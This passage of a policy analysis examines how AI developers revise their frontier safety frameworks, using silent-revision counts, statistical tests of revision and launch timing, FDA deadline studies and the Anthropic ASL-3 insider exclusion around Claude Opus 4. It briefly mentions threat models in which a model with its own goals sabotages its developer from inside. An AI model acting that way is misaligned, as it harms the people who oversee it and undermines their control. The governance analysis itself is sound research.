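A commitment can also become stricter and looser at once. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to reassess a model thoroughly when its effective compute had grown fourfold or when six months of smaller improvements had built up. Effective compute is a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. Version 3.0 replaces these triggers with a Risk Report every three to six months. Reviews may now happen more often, but fourfold growth no longer triggers one. Zhu coded this change as weakened, as with any commitment that moves in both directions. For an accusation about a launch, it's more useful to treat the two parts separately and ask which applied to the model.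 If a much stronger model was ready one month after the last report, the loss of the fourfold trigger matters more than the new reporting schedule.

### Which changes are material

Zhu counts a change as material if it alters at least one of six features of a commitment:

- **Scope**, meaning which models, risks or tests it covers. OpenAI's version 2 has a footnote under which smaller, adapted or compressed versions of a model that is below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures.
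- **Threshold or trigger.** xAI used to accept a model for release only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Since June 2026 its criterion has had no number.
- **Actor**, meaning who has to do it. Google DeepMind replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function".
- **Strength of the obligation.** Google DeepMind once wrote that it "will" update the safety case for a model, its written argument that the risks are low enough, and later that it "may".
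- **Disclosure**, meaning what the developer reveals and to whom. A company that stops publishing test results and sends them only to its board has changed this feature.
- **Consequence.** In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. In version 2 it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place immediately. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account.

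Zhu ranks the strength of an obligation on four levels. The top level covers "must", "will", "commit to" and plain statements of current practice. The second covers "intend to", "aim to" and "expect to", the third "may", "could" and "consider", and the lowest "recommend" and "encourage". A change from "will" to "aim to" is therefore material even if every other word stays the same, but a change from "must" to "will" is not.

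Lists of risks in a safety framework need a separate rule. If a developer promises tests "including" cyber and biological risks, Zhu treats both as guaranteed, so dropping either is a material change. If it promises tests for severe risks "such as" cyber and biological ones, Zhu treats the two as only examples. Lawyers read contracts in much the same way, but the people who write safety frameworks may not have chosen between the two phrases carefully. An accusation that depends on this distinction is weak unless the developer also changed its behaviour.

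### Comparing the changes with the developer's account

The developer's account is whatever the company itself published about the revision, such as a changelog, a table of versions, a redline or a blog post. It doesn't include employees' remarks on social media. For each material change, Zhu asks whether someone who read only this account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

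A change is announced if the developer's own account of the revision says what changed. For example, Meta's changelog states that its measure for "high" risk models went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". A change is partly announced if the account names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not what happened to it. For example, Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. Its changelog mentions only "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", so a reader might guess that the reviews had become more frequent. A change is silent if the account doesn't refer to it at all.

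The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the developer's account fails to identify. It has a strict form, which counts partly announced changes as silent, and a lenient form, which doesn't. If $M$ is the number of material changes, $P$ the number partly announced and $S$ the number silent, then

$$\text{strict rate} = \frac{S + P}{M}, \qquad \text{lenient rate} = \frac{S}{M}.$$

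When OpenAI replaced the first version of its Preparedness Framework with version 2 in April 2025, it made 42 material changes. It announced 18, partly announced 14 and did not announce 10. The strict rate of silent changes includes the partly announced ones and is $(10 + 14)/42$, or 57 per cent. The lenient rate excludes them and is $10/42$, or 24 per cent. The lenient rate is fairer for a single accusation. A journalist can call the 10 unannounced changes silent with little risk of dispute, but should say that OpenAI named the area of the other 14 and left out the substance.

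### Two passages worked through

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* includes a threshold for models that speed up AI research. In version 2.0, as Zhu quotes it, a model reached the threshold if it could be used or had been used to accelerate AI development, with the result that progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0 (2025), a model reaches the threshold if it "has been used" in this way and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

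The company removed the 2x figure and the fixed comparison period. It also dropped the word "can", so a model that could speed up research, but that nobody has yet used for it, no longer seems to meet the definition.

The example introduced by "e.g." was the old definition's only indication of how much acceleration counts as substantial, though Google DeepMind could reply that the rule stands without it. The comparison with 2020 to 2024 wasn't part of the example. Suppose progress is already running at 1.6 times the rate of those years, and a new model raises it to 2.2 times. Under the old definition, the model is above the 2x mark. Under the new one, the company could compare it with the recent, faster rate, get an increase of about 1.4 times, and decide that this isn't substantial. It could also decide that 1.4 times is substantial, which would make the new definition stricter. Outsiders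 can't tell in advance which it will decide, and Zhu codes the change as weakened because the definition no longer includes a number.

Google DeepMind described the revision in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a post saying that the company had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the most critical threats. The post only partly announced the change, because it didn't mention that this definition had lost its 2x figure. The section on past changes in version 3.0 lists only the dates of earlier versions. In version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, that section has a six-item changelog, but the definition still doesn't include the 2x figure.

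Stelling and colleagues had picked out the same edit. They scored frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, ranging from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve frameworks would still score only 54. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the assessment, and both lost points where they had weakened their wording without a clear justification. xAI had promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but changed this to say that it "may notify" them. Google DeepMind had listed what it would use to monitor a model after release, such as misuse incidents and continued testing, but replaced the list with the phrase "post-market monitoring".

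The OpenAI passage shows how easily a comparison can go wrong. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for model releases, so that outsiders could test its models in more depth. Version 2 has no such sentence, and Zhu at first coded the promise as removed. A repeat of the coding turned up a clause in version 2 that lets OpenAI use third-party evaluation at its discretion, and Zhu changed the code to "weakened". The headline "OpenAI drops outside testing" would therefore be false. OpenAI turned the promise into an option and stopped promising access for governments.

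None of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentions this, so the change is silent. The blogger thezvi had warned in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the changelog was incomplete and that readers shouldn't rely on it. Still, the comparison covers only what OpenAI promised, and its embedded assessments of November 2026 show that the weaker promise didn't permanently exclude outsiders.

### How much developers leave out

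Seven of the twelve developers in *Silent Revision* had published at least two labelled versions, and Zhu traced twelve revisions by these seven. xAI made four of the revisions and gave no account of any, so those four have no rate. This table shows the other eight.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
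| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

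A long explanation can still leave out changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 runs to more than 14,000 words and explains at length why the policy was changing, but 27 of the 86 changes are silent even on the lenient reading. One of these removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Across the eight revisions, the strict rate tended to be lower where the developer had published more separate items, and the length of the account made less difference.

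A redline shows every change, but readers still have to interpret it, since it marks a corrected date and a weakened promise the same way. Anthropic described version 3.1, of April 2026, as two minor updates that didn't significantly change the substance, plus smaller edits for style and clarity. Zhu found five material changes in it, four of them weakenings. All five are visible in the redline, but someone who read only Anthropic's description would have missed one of them, a change to the test for which internal models a Risk Report must cover. Zhu argues that the law should require developers to list each material change and its direction.

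Across all twelve revisions, 75 per cent of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Including the 173 entirely new commitments lowers that share to about 48 per cent, so the frameworks were growing while their existing commitments became weaker.

A count like this also gives every clause the same weight. Of OpenAI's 32 changes to existing commitments in version 2, 30 weakened them, yet ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version "clearly better", though underspecified and totally inadequate. One reason was that OpenAI now emphasized the risk that a model with its own goals could do harm while still in use inside the company. The old framework had only one sentence on the subject.

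On the strict reading, developers did not announce 70 per cent of weakenings, against 52 per cent of strengthenings. For example, Google DeepMind's changelog for version 3.1 lists additions, more detail and tighter security, but none of the six weakenings that Zhu found is fully announced. Zhu thinks the pattern fits better with organisations that publicise what they have added and are quieter about what they have loosened, though Zhu doesn't infer intent. If changelog writers were only recording what they set out to do and overlooking the rest, they should overlook both kinds of change about equally.

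The lenient reading supports that idea much less. Its figures are 33 per cent for weakenings and 30 per cent for strengthenings, a gap that could easily be chance. Developers were about as likely to mention the area where they had weakened something as the area where they had strengthened something, but they were less likely to say that the change was a weakening.

The study was also limited by having no independent human coder. Claude models did the first round of coding and the later checks, and Zhu, who wrote the coding rules, settled the disputes. Human coders would also have been preferable because Anthropic, one of the companies in the comparison, makes Claude. The models agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material and on their direction. They agreed much less on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent, with scores of about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect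 agreement and 0 is chance, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate barely moved, from 67 to 64 per cent, but the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 per cent.

The rates also depend on how finely one divides the text. They fall to 49 and 20 per cent when counted by section instead of by commitment. Eight is also a small number of revisions, and there are no comparable figures from other industries to show whether 64 per cent is unusual.

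The most useful result for judging an accusation may be that these changes are common. Each of the eight revisions contained at least six weakenings that the developer hadn't fully announced, whether or not a launch was near. Finding one in the weeks before a release shows that the rule became weaker and that the company didn't make this clear. But it is very weak evidence that the launch was the reason, since nearly any revision would contain one.

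## Testing whether the timing means anything

People usually make the accusation because of the dates, such as when a company weakens a rule on Tuesday and launches a model on Wednesday. Whether the timing supports the accusation depends on which dates are compared, how often the company launches models, and whether it had another reason to publish the rule and the model together.

### Building the timeline

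A rule change has at least four dates: when someone first drafted it, when the company approved it, when it took effect and when the public could read it. A launch also has four: when managers scheduled it, when employees began using the model, when the company decided whether to release it and when the public got access. In this invented example, all eight dates fall within a little over three months.

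| Date | Rule change | Launch |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Staff write the first draft | |
| 10 March | | Managers schedule the launch |
| 20 March | Chief executive approves the change | |
| 28 March | | Employees start using the model |
| 1 April | New rule takes effect inside the company | |
| 25 April | | Chief executive approves the release |
| 6 May | Company publishes the new rule | |
| 12 May | | Public launch |

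An outsider normally sees only the last two dates, which look bad because the company published a looser rule six days before a launch. The company can reply that staff drafted the change five weeks before anyone had scheduled the launch. But the new rule could still have allowed the release, because it was in force inside the company from 1 April and the chief executive approved the release on 25 April. The company would therefore be wrong to argue that the rule can't have allowed the release because it came out eleven days after the approval.

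The first reply is better, but it depends on what was in the February draft. If the loosened clause was already there, the launch probably wasn't the reason for it. If staff were only tidying up the document in February and someone added the clause on 18 March, after the launch was planned, the launch may have been the reason. The timeline therefore needs the date of the clause, which may be much later than the date of the document.

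Employees also started using the model four days before the new rule took effect, though nobody was arguing about those two dates. If the rule covers internal use, the company may have broken the old version, which is a different accusation from changing the rule to allow a launch.

Publication dates can also mislead in the company's favour. If a company has 30 days to publish a new rule, as OpenAI does, a rule published three weeks after a launch may have been in force before the launch.

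Sometimes a developer makes the same change in two documents on different days. On 26 May 2026 Anthropic revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The changelog of its separate compliance framework, reproduced in *Silent Revision*, records a revision to the same threshold, in nearly identical words, on 8 June. A model launched between those dates would have come out after the change to the policy but before the change to the framework.

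Even a good dataset can give the wrong date for a change. *Silent Revision* lists both copies of version 1.1 of Meta's framework under 3 February 2025, because that is the version's date. But the altered copy, which has a narrower scope, is from 28 March. Anyone who relied on the listed date would place a material change almost two months too early.

### What people knew, and when

American courts have a lot of experience with accusations based on timing, because employees punished after complaining about discrimination often have little other evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001) is the leading case on when closeness in time is enough to support such an accusation.

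Breeden sued her employer, a Nevada school district, on 1 April 1997. On 10 April her supervisor told a union official that she was thinking of transferring Breeden to another job, and the transfer went through in May. Breeden's side didn't deliver the court papers to the district until 11 April, and the supervisor swore that she hadn't known about the suit before then, which Breeden didn't dispute. The supervisor was therefore already considering the transfer when she learned of the suit, so the nine days between the suit and her remark don't show retaliation.

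An appeals court had nevertheless sided with Breeden, partly because the transfer came a month after the supervisor learned of the suit. The Supreme Court called that fact immaterial. It said that an employer's going ahead with something it was already contemplating, even if it hadn't made a final decision, is "no evidence whatever of causality".

The same two questions apply to a safety rule. When did the people who changed it learn about the launch date, the failed test or the rival's plans? And were they already planning the change by then? A timeline should include the answers where available. A rival's surprise announcement on 10 May can't explain a clause that the board approved on 9 May, unless someone had warned the company.

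A company can abuse the second question by pointing to an old draft and saying it had always meant to change the rule. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog describes a later case in which an employer punished a worker called Montell "the very next day" after she engaged in protected activity. The employer argued that it had already been considering dismissing her, and it had an extensive written record of her poor performance. The blog advises employers that they must also act consistently with such a record. For an AI developer, the equivalent test is whether the final clause matches the earlier draft and whether the company was following the draft's schedule. A draft is a weak defence if it sat untouched for eight months until a rival launched something.

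The Court also said that if an employee relies on timing alone, the events must be "very close". It cited cases in which three or four months was too long, and said that 20 months suggested no causality at all. Lower courts still use this standard. Pospis Law's *Title VII Retaliation Claim Properly Dismissed; Temporal Proximity Not Shown* (2025) quotes a court that took "very close" to mean less than three or four months and dismissed a claim where the gap was about thirteen months.

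That limit is no use for judging AI companies. Few employees file discrimination complaints several times a year, so a complaint and a punishment in the same quarter is a notable coincidence. But a developer with five evenly spaced launches a year has one every 73 days, so any rule change it makes will come less than three months before a launch. An employee who meets Breeden's standard also has only enough evidence to continue with a claim, not to prove it.

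### How often a coincidence should happen

Suppose a developer changes its rules on a random day. The chance that a launch follows within $w$ days is the share of the calendar that lies within $w$ days before a launch. If the gaps between successive launches are $g_1, g_2, \dots$ and together they make up a period of $T$ days, then

$$P = \frac{\sum_i \min(g_i, w)}{T}.$$

The minimum accounts for overlapping windows. With a 14-day window, a launch 40 days after the previous one adds 14 days, but a launch four days after the previous one adds only four.

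With ten evenly spaced launches a year and a 14-day window, $P$ is 140/365, or 38 per cent. With three launches it is 42/365, or 12 per cent. If the ten launches come in five pairs, with the launches in each pair four days apart, $P$ falls from 38 per cent to 90/365, or 25 per cent.

Critics seldom look at a single revision, though. They look at all of them, and notice the one that came just before a launch. For five independent revisions, the chance that at least one lands in the window is

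$$1 - (1 - P)^5,$$

which is 91 per cent with ten launches a year and 46 per cent with three. So an accuser who searches through five revisions by a company with ten launches will nearly always find a suspicious pair, even if the company picks its revision dates by lottery.

A coincidence is even more likely if the accuser also counts rivals' launches, on the theory that the company was reacting to them. If four companies had ten launches each in a year, and all 40 were evenly spread, there would be one about every nine days. Every day of the year would then be less than 14 days before a launch, so finding one soon after a rule change would be no evidence that the two were connected.

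The accuser should therefore fix the window, the list of launches and the list of revisions before looking at the dates. They have to decide whether a small model or a preview counts as a launch without knowing which answer helps their case. The list of revisions must be complete, including routine ones made nowhere near a launch.

### Eight revisions in 2025

A fair test has to start from a complete list of revisions rather than the pairs that people find striking. Those pairs include Anthropic's revision of 14 May 2025 and its launch of Claude Opus 4 on 22 May, OpenAI's revision of 15 April 2025 and its launch of o3 on 16 April, and Meta's revision of 7 April 2026 and its launch the next day. The table lists all eight labelled revisions of safety frameworks in 2025, which came from four developers. A launch counts if the developer released a new numbered version of its main general-purpose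 model, including public previews. Small and specialised models don't count. The window is 14 days.

The revision dates come from *Silent Revision*. The launch dates are the commonly reported ones and have not yet been checked against the developers' announcements, so the results below are provisional.

| Revision | Date in 2025 | Next main launch | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind 2.0 | 4 February | Gemini 2.0 Pro (experimental), 5 February | 1 |
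| xAI, second draft | 20 February | Grok 4, 9 July | 139 |
| Anthropic 2.1 | 31 March | Claude Opus 4, 22 May | 52 |
| OpenAI 2 | 15 April | o3, 16 April | 1 |
| Anthropic 2.2 | 14 May | Claude Opus 4, 22 May | 8 |
| xAI, August version | 20 August | Grok 4.1, 17 November | 89 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | 22 September | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November | 57 |
| xAI, December version | 30 December | None within the window | More than 14 |

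Three of the eight revisions fall in the window. Whether that is a lot depends on the number of launches. Anthropic had five that year (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5), as did OpenAI (GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2). Google had three (Gemini 2.0 Pro, 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro), as did xAI (Grok 3, Grok 4 and Grok 4.1). Launches by the same company were always at least 14 days apart, so each adds the full 14 days. The chance that a randomly timed revision falls in the window is therefore 70/365, or 19 per cent, for Anthropic and OpenAI, and 42/365, or 12 per cent, for Google DeepMind and xAI.

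If the dates were random, we would expect about 1.15 hits, and the chance of three or more would be about 9 per cent. That is mildly surprising, but most statisticians wouldn't reject chance as an explanation.

The result is also very sensitive to what one counts:

- Gemini 2.0 Pro was experimental, and one could reasonably leave it out. Then there are two hits in eight, and the chance of at least two is about 29 per cent.
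- One could reasonably include material changes that a developer made without a new version number. Only one of the replaced files in the corpus had any, the Meta file that was online by 28 March 2025. Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April. That makes four hits in nine, and the chance of at least four is about 2 per cent.
- Someone who had already seen the table might choose a window of one day. There are two hits in that window, and the chance of at least two is about 0.3 per cent.

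The first two choices are defensible if one makes them in advance. The third would be cheating if one reported the 0.3 per cent without explaining where the window came from. Still, the one-day pairs are harder to attribute to chance than the eight-day pair, and a strict 14-day test ignores that difference. Part of the reason for the close timing is that companies rarely publish policies or launch models at the weekend. If they do either on only about 250 days a year, the figure for the one-day window roughly doubles.

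A more serious problem is that two of the three hits were already among the pairs that people found suspicious. A test is likely to find something when its data include the cases that suggested the idea. A better test would use only later revisions, and the corpus has ten labelled ones from 2026, up to July. Meta's April 2026 revision would be a hit, but adding only that one to the table above would repeat the mistake of picking only the striking pairs. The other nine must be added too, along with every launch by the same developers.

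The calculation also treats the revisions as independent, but they aren't entirely. xAI's version of 30 December 2025 came two days before California's law on frontier AI took effect, and Anthropic first issued its compliance framework eleven days before xAI's version. The law presumably influenced both dates more than any launch did. If a legal deadline leads several companies to revise their rules in the same fortnight, and they also launch models that month, the table will show one coincidence as several hits.

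### When a policy and a model come out together by plan

If a better test did rule out chance, it would show that the dates of the rule and the launch are connected, but the connection may be harmless. A company that has spent months rewriting its safety framework might publish it just before a new model so that the model's system card can report results under it. Or it might want journalists to read about its safety work in the same week as the product. In either case, the dates would be close together whether or not anyone had loosened the rule for the launch.

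One can make this precise with likelihood ratios. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how probable the evidence is under one explanation, divided by how probable it is under another. To update on the evidence, multiply the prior odds by that ratio:

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}.$$

There are three possible explanations for a weakened rule and a launch close together: the company weakened the rule so that it could launch, it planned to publish the two together but weakened the rule for other reasons, or the dates are unrelated. The priors and the 80 per cent figures below are invented. The 20 per cent is roughly the 2025 figure for Anthropic and OpenAI.

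| Explanation | Belief before seeing the dates | Chance of a launch within 14 days | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened for the launch | 10% | 80% | 18% |
| Published together by plan | 30% | 80% | 55% |
| Unrelated | 60% | 20% | 27% |

The accusation has become almost twice as likely, so the timing is some evidence for it. But all of that increase comes from the "unrelated" explanation. Between the accusation and the planned joint publication, the likelihood ratio is 80/80, or 1, so the odds are still one to three. Even if the dates were close enough to rule out chance, the probability of the accusation could rise only to 10/(10 + 30), or 25 per cent.

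Someone who thinks joint publication is rare would start with different numbers and get a higher ceiling. The developer's history helps in estimating how rare it is. If the developer has often published framework updates alongside models, including updates that made the rules stricter, joint publication is probably its normal practice. But a joint publication needs explaining if the developer normally publishes updates months before or after any launch.

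To separate the two explanations, an investigator needs evidence that is much more likely under one than the other. An internal date can be far stronger evidence than the closeness of the public ones. Suppose the loosened clause first appears in a draft the day after the model failed a test that the old rule required. One might expect to find this in 70 per cent of cases where a company weakened the rule for the launch, and in 10 per cent of cases where it only planned to publish the two together. The likelihood ratio is 7, so odds of one to three become seven to three, and the probability that the accusation is true rises from 25 to 70 per cent.

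It also matters which clause the company loosened. A plan to publish a policy in launch week is no reason to loosen the requirement the model was about to miss. If the company loosened ten clauses and none of them applied to the model, the better explanation for the timing is that it planned to release the policy and the model together.

Launches often slip, and a delay can help show whether the policy's timing depended on the launch. If the company postpones the model by three weeks but publishes the policy on the original day, the launch probably wasn't driving the publication date. If the policy also slips by three weeks, someone had linked the two dates, but the delay alone doesn't show whether the reason was a communications plan or a rule that had to change before launch. If the company moves the launch forward because of a rival's announcement and rushes the policy through without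 its usual consultation, a communications plan becomes a less convincing explanation, because it can normally be postponed.

### What drug approvals show about deadlines

Researchers have had far more data to study a similar suspicion, that reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve some drugs because time is running out. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the agency large fees, and in return it has promised to decide on most applications by a deadline. By 2008 the target was to decide on 90 per cent of new drug applications within 10 months.

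In a study published in March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, tested this by comparing drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. He counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later received the strongest type of warning label or left the market. Of the drugs approved shortly before a deadline, 14 per cent had such a problem, compared with 3 per cent of the others.

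The FDA found mistakes in Carpenter's data. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, he admitted leaving out four or five warnings but said that the agency's own records had missed "a whole bunch". He released his raw data and a 151-page memo. In the corrected figures, which cover 1993 to 2005, 15 per cent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had a problem, compared with 5 per cent of the 226 others. The deadline drugs were therefore three times as likely to have a problem, down from almost five times in the original figures. The main finding survived, but a handful of missing records had changed its size considerably, and the same could happen in an analysis of only eight revisions.

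The dispute continued in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), where Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues used a richer set of drug approvals. They found that decisions pile up before deadlines and that time pressure is associated with worse safety results after drugs reach the market. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli commented on that analysis in *Time Enough for Safety*. Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had also written a letter about the original study, so the agency's side had an interest in the outcome, though that doesn't make its objections wrong.

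One objection to any study like this is that difficult drugs take longer to review. They would tend to be decided on near the deadline and might also be more dangerous, even if the deadline made no one careless. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) provides some evidence against this explanation. It found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and just before major national holidays, when no formal deadline applies. The drugs approved at those times were associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, especially the drugs that regulators had rushed most. An approaching holiday doesn't make a drug harder to review, so it's more plausible that the regulators were hurrying.

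I think this suggests that deadlines can affect the safety decisions of careful professionals, even those who don't profit from early approval. A developer racing a rival has a stronger motive to hurry.

But these studies are about groups of decisions. About 13 of the 88 drugs (15 per cent) had a severe problem. At the rate for other drugs, about four would have had one anyway, so perhaps nine were extra, and the figures don't show which nine. The other 75 had no such problem in the data. Someone who accused the FDA of rushing a particular drug would need the records of that review.

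The drug researchers could also measure what happened to patients. For safety frameworks, the closest equivalent is whether the changes weaken or strengthen the rules. If companies loosen rules for the sake of launches, revisions just before a launch should contain a larger share of weakenings than revisions at other times. The counts in *Silent Revision* allow a rough comparison. Two of the revisions came a day before a launch. OpenAI's weakened 30 of the 32 existing commitments it changed, while Meta's, in April 2026, weakened only 11 of 24. Two others had no main launch for weeks afterwards. xAI's, in August 2025, weakened 17 of 27, and Google DeepMind's, in September 2025, weakened nearly three quarters. The revisions just before a launch therefore had both the highest and the lowest shares of weakenings. Four revisions are far too few to rule out an effect, but so far there is no sign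 that rules get looser as a launch approaches.

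## Testing whether the launch needed the change

Dates can't show that a launch depended on a rule change. The old-rule test tackles that directly, by asking whether the company could have released the model on the same day if it had left the rule alone. It has three steps:

1. Take the last text in force before the change and write down what it required of this model.
2. Look in the system card and related reports for evidence that the company had met each requirement by the release date.
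3. Conclude that the change was unnecessary, that it was necessary, or that the public record can't say.

Suppose a company requires outside testers to spend 200 hours attacking a model's safeguards. A week before a launch, it lowers the requirement to 100 hours. If the system card reports 150 hours, the company couldn't have launched without the change, but if it reports 230, it could have. If the card mentions only "extensive" testing, an outsider can't tell whether the launch needed the change.

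Only the requirements that the company changed are relevant here. If the testers also skipped a test that both versions of the rule require, the company broke the rule, which is a different accusation from changing it to allow the launch.

The record often doesn't show whether a launch needed the change, because developers write system cards to show that they followed the rules in force at launch. They have little reason to report how a model did against a requirement they have just deleted. A company that met the old requirement easily and one that missed it badly may therefore publish very similar cards.

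The test should also cover exceptions in the old rules. If the chief executive could have approved a substitute safeguard under the old rule, the launch might have gone ahead without an amendment. The accuser has to check whether the company met the exception's conditions, and the company can't just point out that the exception existed.

For rules that govern internal use, the relevant day is when employees got the model. If a requirement is ambiguous, it's best to run the test for each reasonable reading and report every result. Picking only the reading that supports the accusation is the same mistake as picking a 14-day window after looking at the dates.

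### What follows from each verdict

A rule change the launch didn't need can still do harm later. The company whose testers logged 230 hours can launch its next model after 100, and nobody will have to approve or explain an amendment, because the lower figure will already be the rule. A calculating company might prefer to loosen its rules when no launch depends on it, since anyone who checks the nearest launch against the old rules will find nothing wrong. The test should therefore be repeated for later models, still using the rules from before the change.

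A change can be justified even if the launch needed it, as with the flawed test that a model passed by repeating a textbook. A ban may also no longer be needed. If a developer refused to release models with certain dangerous abilities because it had no way to block them, and it now has filters that work, the ban keeps a reasonably safe product off the market. The developer should be able to produce evidence from before the rule change that the filters work, ideally from someone who didn't need the launch to go ahead.

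Nor does the test show motive. A verdict of "necessary" establishes the fourth proposition and leaves the third open.

### Anthropic's insiders and Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic required a set of safeguards called ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some were meant to stop customers from misusing the model. Others, the ASL-3 Security Standard, were meant to stop people from stealing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief with the weights can run the model without the developer's protections. The standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate spies and its own employees.

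Until 14 May, the only employees it explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the exclusion covers all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Employees count as sophisticated, regardless of skill, if they have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. An engineer with routine access who takes a bribe from a criminal gang to steal the weights is therefore now out of scope, even if the theft is clumsy.

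Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. The weapons danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, is more likely to cause that than theft is, and relatively few employees could steal the weights. ASL-3 security is also required for models that can do all the work of a junior AI researcher. With those models, Anthropic mainly worries that the model itself will sabotage the company from inside, which can happen without anyone stealing the weights. Anthropic calls the revision minor on its policy page.

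Claude Opus 4 came out eight days later, and the following day Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected publicly to the change. He argued that people might steal the weights for other reasons, and that the model could then spread to weapons makers or help a less careful developer speed up its own research. He also noted that outsiders don't know how many employees can get this access. If most technical staff can, the exclusion is large. The exclusion could also weaken protection against criminal hackers, whom the rules still cover, because they often break in through an employee's account.

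The old standard could have blocked the launch only if ASL-3 was compulsory for Claude Opus 4. It very probably was, even though Anthropic, in announcing the ASL-3 protections, described the decision to use them as proactive and said it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. The company had to apply ASL-3 unless it had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, and by its own account it hadn't.

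It is harder to tell whether Anthropic's security met the old standard. The company reported more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights and preliminary limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Both would hinder a dishonest employee. But the company also said it would keep improving protections against "more sophisticated insider threats". That doesn't prove its security fell short, since a company can meet a standard and still want to do better.

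Greenblatt suspected that the security Anthropic had ready was good enough for the new standard but not for the old one, because otherwise he saw little reason to change it. If so, Anthropic may have been out of compliance before 14 May. The security standard applies to storing a model as well as releasing it, so the duty would have begun when the company found that it couldn't rule out the threshold. He also set out ways in which Anthropic could have complied:

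- It had temporary measures that met the old standard but were too costly to keep up. It could also have deleted any copies of the weights outside secure storage until it changed the rule.
- A last-minute security assessment found weaknesses, and Anthropic relied on temporary measures until the change. Greenblatt thought it would be bad for compliance to depend on such a late check.
- Anthropic decided that it couldn't rule out the threshold only after 14 May, so the old standard never applied to the model. That would mean it decided at most eight days before the launch. Greenblatt said it would be especially bad if the company had delayed its tests until the rule was easier to meet.

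Another possibility is that Anthropic's permanent security already met the old standard and the company narrowed the rule because it thought the old wording required too much.

Greenblatt was mainly asking whether Anthropic broke its rule before changing it. The old-rule test is whether the launch on 22 May would have broken the old rule, so the two answers can differ. For example, if Anthropic made its decision about the threshold on 16 May, it broke nothing before the change. But if its security was below the old standard, the launch still needed the change, because that standard would have applied on 22 May under the old text.

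Anthropic's policy also allowed the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve interim measures that gave the same assurance as ASL-3, as long as they shared the plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If Anthropic had such measures in place and could have maintained them, it could have launched under the old rule, though at a higher cost.

Anthropic's published reasons explain why the old protection wasn't worth having, but don't show whether the company had it. Asked about a different commitment, a spokesperson told Obsolete that Anthropic has a "defined process" for changing the policy and is rigorous about it. A good approval process is compatible with every possibility above.

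The public record therefore doesn't show whether the launch needed the change. Greenblatt's inference is somewhat plausible, since companies don't usually narrow a security standard in the week before they first rely on it. But the inference rests on the lack of another obvious motive, which is weak evidence about what the security team had built.

He didn't think slightly weaker security for Claude Opus 4 was a big deal in itself. He was more concerned about later models, because ASL-3 security has to be enough for every model up to the next threshold. An exclusion could matter much more for a model that is nearly capable enough to need ASL-4 than it does for Claude Opus 4.

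### OpenAI's version 2 and o3

OpenAI launched the models o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025, the day after it published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. Only a few of the changes in version 2 could have affected these models.

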